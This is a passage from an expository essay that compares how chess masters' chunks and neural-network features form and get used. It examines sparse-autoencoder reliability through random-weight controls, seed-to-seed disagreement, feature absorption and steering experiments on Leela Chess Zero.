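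*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time. Two of the features it describes respond to the word endings "-ans", as in "vans", and "-ists". Both had more effect after training on a billion words and word fragments than after training on 286 billion. Checkpoints that were far apart were harder to compare because more of the crosscoder's entries never became active.

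A crosscoder also has trouble with a feature that changes its meaning. Each entry has one set of strengths for all checkpoints, so it must respond to the same texts throughout. A feature that began with "vans" and gradually broadened to all vehicles might appear as one entry that fades and another that grows. Ge and colleagues found something similar when they traced how a model matches a verb to its subject: different features contributed most at different checkpoints. This alone doesn't show whether new features replaced old ones or the same features changed. CHREST avoids the problem because a node stays the same node when the program adds a piece to it.

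When a network "learns" something also depends on where researchers look. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a Pythia model the beginning "The keys to the cabinet". At training step 1,000, the model scored "is" above "are". The researchers kept its final activation but replaced its output weights, which convert that activation into word scores, with those from the end of training. "Are" then scored higher than "is". The model already had usable information about the plural subject before its own output weights could turn it into the right verb.

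To test whether those output weights control the delay, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast these weights learned. When the weights learned faster, the gap closed sooner and the models' final performance changed little. They trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a chess network too, the training step at which it starts to play sensible moves around a castled king may mark a change in its output weights rather than the formation of a feature.

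### A dictionary that never plays

Researchers train an ordinary SAE only on the network's activations, after the network's weights have stopped changing. The SAE doesn't choose moves or receive game results, and its training objective favours features that occur often.

Unlike the network, neither this dictionary nor CHREST is trained to win. CHREST stores groups of pieces because they recur. Both describe material that a master or a network produced. But CHREST takes the board itself as input, whereas the SAE takes the network's representation of it. If the network discards a pawn's position, further training won't let the SAE recover it.

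CHREST also keeps adding nodes for as long as it meets new patterns, while an SAE's dictionary has a fixed size from the start.

| | Person, as modelled by CHREST | Chess network | Researcher's SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Boards | Boards or lists of moves | The network's activations |
| Goal | Recognise familiar groups | Predict moves or results | Rebuild activations from few entries |
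| Limit on use | About three chunks in short-term memory | Interference between active features | Sparsity penalty |
| Storage | One node at a time | Small changes to all weights | Small changes to all entries |
| Overlap | Separate nodes | Features share neurons | Separate entries with overlapping arrows |

### Which differences change the meaning of a unit

The goal of the learning process matters most. If CHREST stores a castled king, the pieces must have often stood together in the games it scanned. If a network has a feature for the same formation, the feature probably helped with prediction at some point in training. An SAE entry for it shows only that the entry was an efficient way to rebuild part of the activations. Human players are more complicated than CHREST because they study to win, and what they find important may affect what they remember. The two students show that a chunk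 can form without this influence.

The capacity limit matters nearly as much, because without it chunks wouldn't help people. A network can represent the king and each pawn separately, rather than fitting the board into three labels, as long as interference between active features stays small. Combining them helps the network only if the combination predicts something that the separate pieces do not. The SAE's penalty, however, rewards combinations, as the castling example showed, so it acts as a rough substitute for the human limit.

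The amount of practice affects which units a learner has and how reliable they are, but it has less effect on what they mean. AlphaZero's 136 million games let it learn patterns that a person would never see often enough to remember, and they probably explain part of its strength. But a castled king is the same kind of unit whether a learner has seen it a thousand times or a million.

Whether storage is sudden or gradual matters mainly for working out when a chunk or feature formed. Researchers can look up the step at which CHREST added a node, but the date they give a network feature depends on how they measure it and how strong they require it to be. Once formed, a feature that grew slowly can be as specific as one that appeared abruptly. Researchers also cannot tell from the shape of a learning curve whether people store chunks suddenly or gradually, because CHREST adds its nodes one by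 one and its recall still improves along much the same smooth curve as the students' did.

Gobet calls a system modular if it is possible to add, change or delete one item more or less independently of the rest. He counts trees like CHREST's as modular and distributed neural networks as non-modular. Deleting the castled-king node from CHREST would leave most other chunks unchanged, but removing the corresponding direction from a network could also weaken any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Further training can have similar side effects. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to track how features change, and how much of the network's capacity each one keeps, as a model learns successive tasks.

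The contrast between people and networks may be smaller than it seems. Gobet grants that modules might emerge in a neural network as it learns. CHREST describes memory as patterns and links and does not model the brain's neurons. A player's chunks could behave like separate items in a recall experiment even if the brain stores them in overlapping groups of cells. The separate nodes are therefore part of the theory and have not been observed in the brain.

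## How can one tell whether the units belong to the learner or to the method?

An SAE's dictionary may contain a "castled king" entry because the network learned the formation as a unit. But the pieces may also stand together in so many games that almost any method would group them, or the sparsity penalty may have merged features that the network keeps separate. The entry would look much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to see what the method produces when they replace part of the experiment with something random.

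### What to randomise

| Randomised | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Does the result depend on familiar arrangements? | Chess pieces scattered over the board |
| The learner | Does it depend on what the learner has learned? | A network with random weights |
| The measuring instrument | Does it depend on how well the method was fitted to the learner? | An SAE with some weights fixed at random values |

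Chess experiments with random boards vary only the positions shown to players. They show that a master's advantage in recall depends mostly on familiar arrangements, but they can't show whether a two-second pause marks a real boundary between chunks.

Researchers cannot randomise a master's memory, so the closest thing to a control for the learner is a beginner. They could easily randomise the method by dividing the series of placements at random points instead of at long pauses. Pairs of pieces within a group would then, on average, be related in the same ways as pairs on either side of a boundary. Chase and Simon's figures already show that the two-second rule does better than this, because pairs placed with long pauses between them were unrelated far more often than pairs placed with short pauses.

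Networks allow all three controls, and the second and third have produced the most troubling results for SAEs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. One random version was the model before training. In two others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, though one of these kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers the model looks up for each word or word fragment). They also gave the trained model fresh noise as input in place of every embedding.

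The SAEs were scored with a common automatic test. A language model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a description, such as "words related to economic development". It is then given passages with some words marked and predicts from the description whether those words activate the entry. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect description scores 1.

In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The random networks did relatively worse in the smallest models.

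A random network can produce entries that are easy to describe because it doesn't destroy the information in its input. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few arrows, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The result is still a sum of a few arrows with the same strengths $z_i$, but the arrows are different, and an SAE can learn the new ones. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication. Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random networks with such steps may preserve this structure or even make it clearer, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

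The entries differed more than their scores did. One entry from a random network was active on "Stark" in Starkville (a town), Stark Raving Solutions (a company) and Tony Stark (a film character). Such an entry is easy to describe but involves no understanding of the text. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words. An entry that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had entries that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

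Training therefore changes what an SAE finds, but the automatic test misses much of the change, so a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary describes anything the network has learned.

### Why the chess result was different

This seems to conflict with the chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs on a random network scored almost zero at recovering piece locations. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results differ because concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a method that looks for a few active entries, whereas useful concepts in chess need not be rare. That may be true of some chess concepts, but piece locations are sparse too.

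The difference in what the two tests measure explains more. In the language test, any property that fits an entry counts, even the presence of one particular word, and a random network passes that information along. The chess test checks for facts chosen in advance, most of which are not stated in the list of moves. For example, "Nf3" shows that a knight has arrived on f3, but the knight may since have moved on or been captured. Determining whether it is still there requires combining many moves, which random weights don't do.

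The rest of the chess results support this explanation. SAEs on the random network did well on properties that correlate with the text or the move number, such as whether a player still has a queen. A language test could be made as demanding as the chess test. In a story where Anna finds a key and later gives it to Ben, an SAE on a random network might well have an entry for "key", but it should not have one for "Ben has the key".

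### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the learner does not test the SAE. A trained network may contain a clear representation of the board while the SAE divides it up wrongly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data, where they knew the right answer, and then with real language models.

The artificial data had 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies varied as they do in real models, from about three in a million activations to about six in a hundred. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active at a time.

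The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert_2^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always giving the average activation. Another check measured how closely the nearest dictionary entry matched each true feature.

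| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for every activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains a series of dictionaries, each containing the smaller ones.

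With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, although three of them missed more than 90% of the features. The features they missed were mostly rare. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the rest.

That can't be the reason when all features are equally common, yet the three weaker designs still explained about 67%. The size of the dictionary helps here. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, enough to account for about 12% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions one after another, each to fit what the earlier ones left over, would account for roughly 90%. An SAE has to choose all 20 at once, so it needs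 some training to do well, but it doesn't have to learn the true features.

These features were independent of one another, which real features are not, so Korznikov and colleagues also used a published benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true features. The other three did much worse, although they explained between 77% and 84% of the variance at the same sparsity.

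Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had random parts. In the first, the dictionary arrows were fixed in random directions and only the encoder learned. In the second, the arrows could turn, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so the SAE could learn only the thresholds and the arrows, and the random weights largely determined when each entry became active.

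They then applied the usual tests, probing and causal editing. Probing finds the single entry that best predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, after the researchers replace some of the entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. These are the scores for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with a BatchTopK dictionary of 73,728 entries.

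| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Arrows kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Arrows fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the automatic description test, the best version with random parts scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will predict a news topic by chance.

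The conclusion is sound, but the paper's word "match" is too strong for these results. The best probing score and the best editing score come from different versions, and no single version equals the trained SAE on every measure. Trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

None of the versions is completely random. An SAE with fixed arrows can still learn when each entry should be active, which is all that the probing test uses. An arrow that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. If a true feature lies at right angles to that starting direction, the arrow can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows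 only about 0.31. At that limit, probing scores fell to 0.64 and causal editing scores to 0.68, so most of the performance remained, but even these arrows could learn something.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Chess would be a good place to repeat their test. If an SAE with fixed random arrows identified the 768 combinations of piece and square nearly as well as a trained one, the chess scores would also be weak evidence about the dictionary. If it did much worse, the chess scores would be a better test than the scores in the table.

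### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Another way to check an SAE is to train a second one on the same activations. If the first SAE's dictionary lists the network's own features, the second should list the same ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of a small Pythia model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its arrows both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama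 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, shared 30%.

Entries that appeared in only one dictionary scored lower on average in the description test, but many were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet the entry it was matched with in the other dictionary was unrelated. A clear meaning therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would produce the same entry.

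Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, although TopK SAEs were best at recovering the artificial features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can behave alike without containing reproducible features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared, matching entries only by the similarity of their arrows. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries reappeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

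Removing the entries that failed to reappear harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable entries did, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower activity. The descriptions of these entries often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of describing the same region of activation space. Suppose that one SAE has three arrows at right angles, and another has these three:

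$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Each coordinate is a cosine similarity with one of the first SAE's arrows. The highest is 0.67, so no entries match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries behave somewhat like this. Their individual arrows change from run to run, but the space they cover remains similar. In that case the network has structure there, but the SAE can divide it into units in more than one way.

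### Larger dictionaries have different units

The researcher chooses the number of entries, and this choice affects what counts as one unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any number of entries gives the right list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains only units that can't be divided further.

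Researchers compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, whose dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 entries. When they inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. One of these entries responded to the phrase "make sure". In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768. Other entries made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information in another form.

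Larger dictionaries fill gaps, but they also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active entry instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours this, as it would favour a single entry for the five pieces of a castled formation.

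To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the arrows of the first. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE has its own sparsity target and dictionary size, and it explained only 55% of the variation in the arrows. Its parts are therefore no more certain to be the network's real units than the Einstein entry is.

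Larger dictionaries can also split a feature into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one SAE with separate entries for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L". This splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both entries and add them together. The paper also describes a more misleading effect called absorption.

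One entry in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A separate entry for "short" was active instead. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer entries are active, which is also why an SAE can merge the pieces of a castled king. If the "short" entry points in the combined direction of "short" and "starts with S", it can reconstruct the activation without the other entry. The combined direction causes no errors because "short" always starts with S.

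Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only with another, it merged the two in this way. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" entry in Gemma, the entry no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

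In chess, an entry for a pawn on h2 might be active on most boards but inactive when the king has castled behind it, because a castled-king entry is active instead. A researcher who looked only at the boards where the pawn entry was active would miss the problem. This effect may explain part of the low coverage in the chess experiments.

CHREST's behavior looks similar, since it follows its tree to the most specific matching chunk and does not output the smaller ones separately. But this is a hypothesis about the player's memory, whereas absorption comes from the SAE's training and does not show that the network itself ignores the pawn.

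Chess psychology has had a similar problem with its methods. Changing the rule for dividing the pauses changes the chunks, and the typical largest chunk roughly doubled when masters used a mouse instead of picking up pieces. Researchers could explain that increase by how few pieces a hand can hold. SAE researchers can predict that a larger dictionary will favour more specific combinations, but they do not yet have an equivalent reason to prefer the units from one dictionary size over those from another.

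### How researchers have responded

Several of these critics still think SAEs are useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses, and such a division can be useful even if others are possible.

This reply works well when there is a separate test of success. In experiments with supernodes in language models, for example, changing the chosen groups of features altered an answer about a state capital far more often than changing random features did. But the experiments did not compare a trained dictionary with one that had random parts. They are evidence that the chosen groups are useful, but they do not show that the network contains exactly those groups.

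The reply is weaker when safety depends on a complete list. If researchers use one entry to detect deception, for instance, absorption could make it fail in exactly the cases that matter, and the entry's other activations would not reveal the failure. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports other hidden problems: some entries duplicate others, and some have more than one meaning.

Newer designs try to make the dictionary more reliable. In Matryoshka SAEs, the smaller dictionaries must work without the larger ones, which should keep general features from disappearing into specific ones. In the artificial data, however, this design recovered a few more medium-frequency features but fewer of the most common ones, and its total stayed within the same 7–9%. Gerasimov and colleagues combined entries from many training runs, removed duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often to start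 a new SAE. After brief further training, it had more stable entries than an ordinary SAE and explained almost the same amount of variance.

Stability across seeds does not prove that an entry belongs to the network, because two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty will often produce the same error. If the penalty favours a single castled-king entry, it will do so across runs.

By late 2026, two leading laboratories had given less priority to finding complete lists of features. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research less priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described a wider change in the team's work in December 2025, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards specific safety problems where researchers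 can measure progress.

Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. His reasons are mostly practical. For example, models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. This change in priorities is not a finding that SAE features are unreal.

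Anthropic still develops SAEs. The June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But some of Anthropic's newer methods do not use an SAE dictionary. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, and the October issue of *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version that filters out spurious results. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text.

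Changing the method doesn't remove the need for controls. A readout in words avoids having to choose a dictionary size, but it may describe a unit badly if no word exists for it. Its description of an activation could also be plausible but inaccurate. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the method produces equally convincing text for a network with random weights.

### Looking for agreement between independent methods

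Chase and Simon could not see chunks directly either. Their best evidence was the agreement between glances in the copy task and pauses in the recall task. Each method could have been misleading, but two different mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

SAE researchers could look for the same kind of agreement between an SAE and a second method, which should divide up the network's knowledge without a dictionary or a sparsity penalty. Training the same SAE twice is not enough, because both runs use the same loss.

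With a chess network that receives the board as input, researchers could use the SAE to list which pieces share an entry. Separately, they could remove pieces from the board and record how the network's estimate of White's chances changes. Suppose removing the pawn on g2 lowers the estimate by 4 percentage points, removing the pawn on h2 lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 15. The extra 8 points suggest that the network treats the two pawns as connected. Researchers could do this for every pair of pieces and check whether the pairs with large extra effects also share SAE entries.

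Some agreement would arise because neighbouring pieces often appear together and affect one another under the rules of chess. The comparison should therefore use pairs that are equally close and occur together equally often in real games. Researchers should also repeat it with a random network and with an SAE with random parts. If the trained SAE's groups matched the removal test much better than either control's did, they would be more likely to reflect how the network itself handles the pieces.

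## Do the stored units guide the choice of moves?

Evidence that a player has stored a group of pieces is not enough to show that the player uses it to choose moves. The two students in the fifteen-session training study learned large chunks without knowing the rules, so they could not have used those chunks to play. A network may likewise contain information that has no effect on its output.

### Patterns that suggest moves

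Chase and Simon proposed that chunks guide play. In their account, as Gobet describes it, each familiar chunk works like the "if" part of an "if–then" rule. Recognising the chunk on the board brings possible moves to mind, which the player examines one at a time. The player makes a move in the "mind's eye", a mental picture of the board, and then recognises chunks in the new position, which suggest further moves.

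Suppose a master playing White recognises a castled Black king that has no knight defending the pawn on h7. This pattern may suggest sacrificing a bishop on h7. The master imagines the bishop taking the pawn and the king taking the bishop. The imagined position contains another familiar pattern, a king on h7 with a white knight ready to give check from g5, and the master continues from there.

Dennis Holding, who had argued that 50,000 chunks was too high an estimate, offered a different explanation called SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge). According to SEEK, masters play better because they search more and better, judge the positions at the end of their calculations more accurately, and know more about chess. In this account, their knowledge is mostly general, and much of it is verbal. They remember the gist of a position and do not need to recognise chunks to find good moves.

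Holding also objected that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found were groups of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that many were too small to be informative. He thought recognition could help only with the first move, since later positions exist only in the player's head. He also pointed to evidence that strong players search deeper than De Groot had found.

In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) reply that Chase and Simon did include search in their theory. Recognition also works on imagined positions, so it can guide every step of a search. Pawn groups show where other pieces belong, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn. Gobet and Simon accept that stronger players search deeper on average, but say the difference is small and that stronger players do not consider more alternatives.

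They mainly argue that something must narrow the search. If each player has 30 legal moves at each turn, there are $30^4 = 810{,}000$ ways to play the next four turns. Considering only three moves at each turn leaves $3^4 = 81$. SEEK doesn't explain how a master finds those three. Holding suggested that masters playing speed chess quickly identify a goal and search around it, but he didn't say how they identify the goal.

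Chunking theory makes more definite predictions, which is a good reason to prefer it as a theory to test, but this isn't evidence that players find their moves by recognising chunks. A 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, which Gobet and Simon cite, provides better evidence. When a position contained both a familiar way to force checkmate and a shorter but unusual one, players tended to choose the familiar one. The familiar pattern evidently influenced their choice, since better calculation alone would favour the shorter solution. But the study doesn't show that these patterns are the same groups of pieces that appear in recall.

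### Better moves without better recall

In 1982, Holding and Robert Reynolds tested players, from novices to experts, on random positions. The players saw each position for a few seconds and tried to recall it, and they also searched for the best move. Stronger players did not recall more, but they found better moves. If skill depends on recognising familiar groups, it is hard to see why stronger players had an advantage on boards with so few of them.

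Gobet and Simon answer that a recall test on the first position misses any patterns that players recognise later in their search. This is true but doesn't fully solve the problem, because most pieces on a scattered board are still scattered after a few moves, so large familiar groups should remain rare. Players could still recognise a fork or a pin, but that is general knowledge rather than a chunk. Their answer therefore works best if much of the pattern knowledge that guides play is of a kind that recall experiments don't measure.

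The recall result is also less certain than it seemed in 1982, because later work found that stronger players recall slightly more from random positions. Their advantage in choosing moves still needs an explanation.

### Better recall without better moves

The opposite case is a person who remembers positions well but can't play. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, describes a training study that tested whether a person can develop superior memory for chess positions without understanding what they mean. Someone with minimal knowledge of chess practised recalling briefly shown positions.

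Recall can improve a great deal without any playing skill. By the end of the fifteen-session study, its two students, who had not learned the rules, recalled 35% and 42% of the pieces. Class A players, who are strong club players, recalled 34.5% in the mirror-image study when left and right were unchanged. However, the tests differed, and the students had seen some of their positions before.

Chase and Simon's theory can accommodate this result, because it requires both a chunk and a link from that chunk to a move, and the students had no opportunity to learn the links. But the result makes a correlation between recall and playing strength hard to interpret. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports research that connects novices' memory for familiar patterns with early chess skill. Knowing the patterns may help novices play better, but playing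 more games could also improve both their memory and their moves.

A 1979 experiment by David Lane and Lynn Robertson links memory and choice more closely. As Ericsson recounts, they asked good players to choose the best move in a position and then gave them a recall test. Players who knew the test was coming remembered about as much as those who didn't. When the task was to count the pieces on light and dark squares instead, players who expected the test remembered much more than those who didn't. Choosing a move evidently makes players store the position about as well as if they were trying to memorise it. But players might store groups of pieces as a by-product of thinking about the move, so the result doesn't show that those groups suggested it.

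Blindfold chess players cannot see the board, so they must remember where every piece is. Ericsson describes a player rated just below master who could play this way at close to his normal strength. His success alone doesn't show whether he remembered groups of pieces, single pieces or both.

Researchers can also interfere with a player's thinking by adding a second task. According to Gobet and Simon, tasks that occupy visual and spatial memory, or general attention, impair recall or problem-solving in chess, while tasks that occupy only speech do not. This counts against Holding's emphasis on verbal knowledge. But the second task affects every position and every chunk, so this method can't show what would happen if a master forgot one formation and kept all the others.

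### Removing one feature from a network

Researchers can do something close to this with a network by changing its activations and seeing whether its moves change too. They need this test because probes like those that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero can't show whether the concepts they find affect its moves.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues used their catalogue of features from Leela Chess Zero for such tests. They steered a feature by changing the activation $\mathbf{h}$ to

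$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,a\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's present strength, $\mathbf{d}$ is the vector it adds to the activation, and $\alpha$ is a number the researcher chooses. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution. Setting it to −2 subtracts the contribution twice, which can push the activation to a value the network would not normally produce.

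To explain a move, Lin and colleagues removed the active features one at a time and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features and connected two if removing the earlier one changed the strength of the later one. They call the resulting map a reasoning pathway.

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7 and a black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from reaching h7.

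The network used both facts. Three features carried information from d3 to h7 about the bishop. When Lin and colleagues blocked this information, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. Steering the three features at −2 lowered it to 0.7%, but this larger effect is harder to interpret because the setting is unusual. Another feature, which marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, reduced the probability to 9.3%.

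These tests show that the network had the information it needed to find the mate, so they don't explain why the probability was so low. Lin and colleagues found that White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, had a surprisingly large effect. In one test, they removed the pawn from the board. In another, they left it there and removed, only at g2, the contribution of a feature that detects White's pawns.

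| Move | Original position | No pawn on g2 | Pawn feature removed on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The two changes had almost the same effect, which is strong evidence that information about this pawn was making the network less likely to choose the mating move. Lin and colleagues think that the network gave too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and removing the pawn feature made a later feature, related to exchanging queens, 37% weaker. They suggest that the network then treated the queen as unprotected and favoured moving it. A feature for threats from an opposing rook or queen also became inactive on g2 and active on g7.

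The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the pawn matters. Steering the queen-exchange feature at −2 raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62 points. Copying the threat feature to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by only 3.2 points. Most of the pawn's effect must therefore pass through other features, or through combinations that these tests did not reproduce.

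The features in the example detect single pieces or relations such as defence. The experiment therefore shows that Leela uses some of the features researchers have found, but it does not show that Leela uses formations the way masters are thought to use chunks.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was 1.6%, or about three features. This somewhat resembles Chase and Simon's idea that different patterns suggest different moves. But the network's design probably explains part of the separation. Leela calculates each move's score from the activations on just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands, so features near the end of the network will tend to concern one move.

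### Looking ahead without an external search

The dispute between recognition and search also applies to a single network, which might choose a move because the position contains a familiar pattern or might compute what will happen next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using an earlier version of Leela without its usual search program.

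The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece removed. They then copied the activation for one square in one layer from the second run into the first. If the network became much less likely to choose the correct move, that activation must have contained information the network needed.

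They measured the change in log odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. Changing the network's tenth-layer values for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% to about 37%. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move would therefore depend heavily on what it had computed about h4, where no piece had yet moved.

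They also found an attention head that often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The head has 4,096 connections between squares. Cutting just the one from the third move's square to the first's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and typically had a much larger effect than cutting all the others at once. A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

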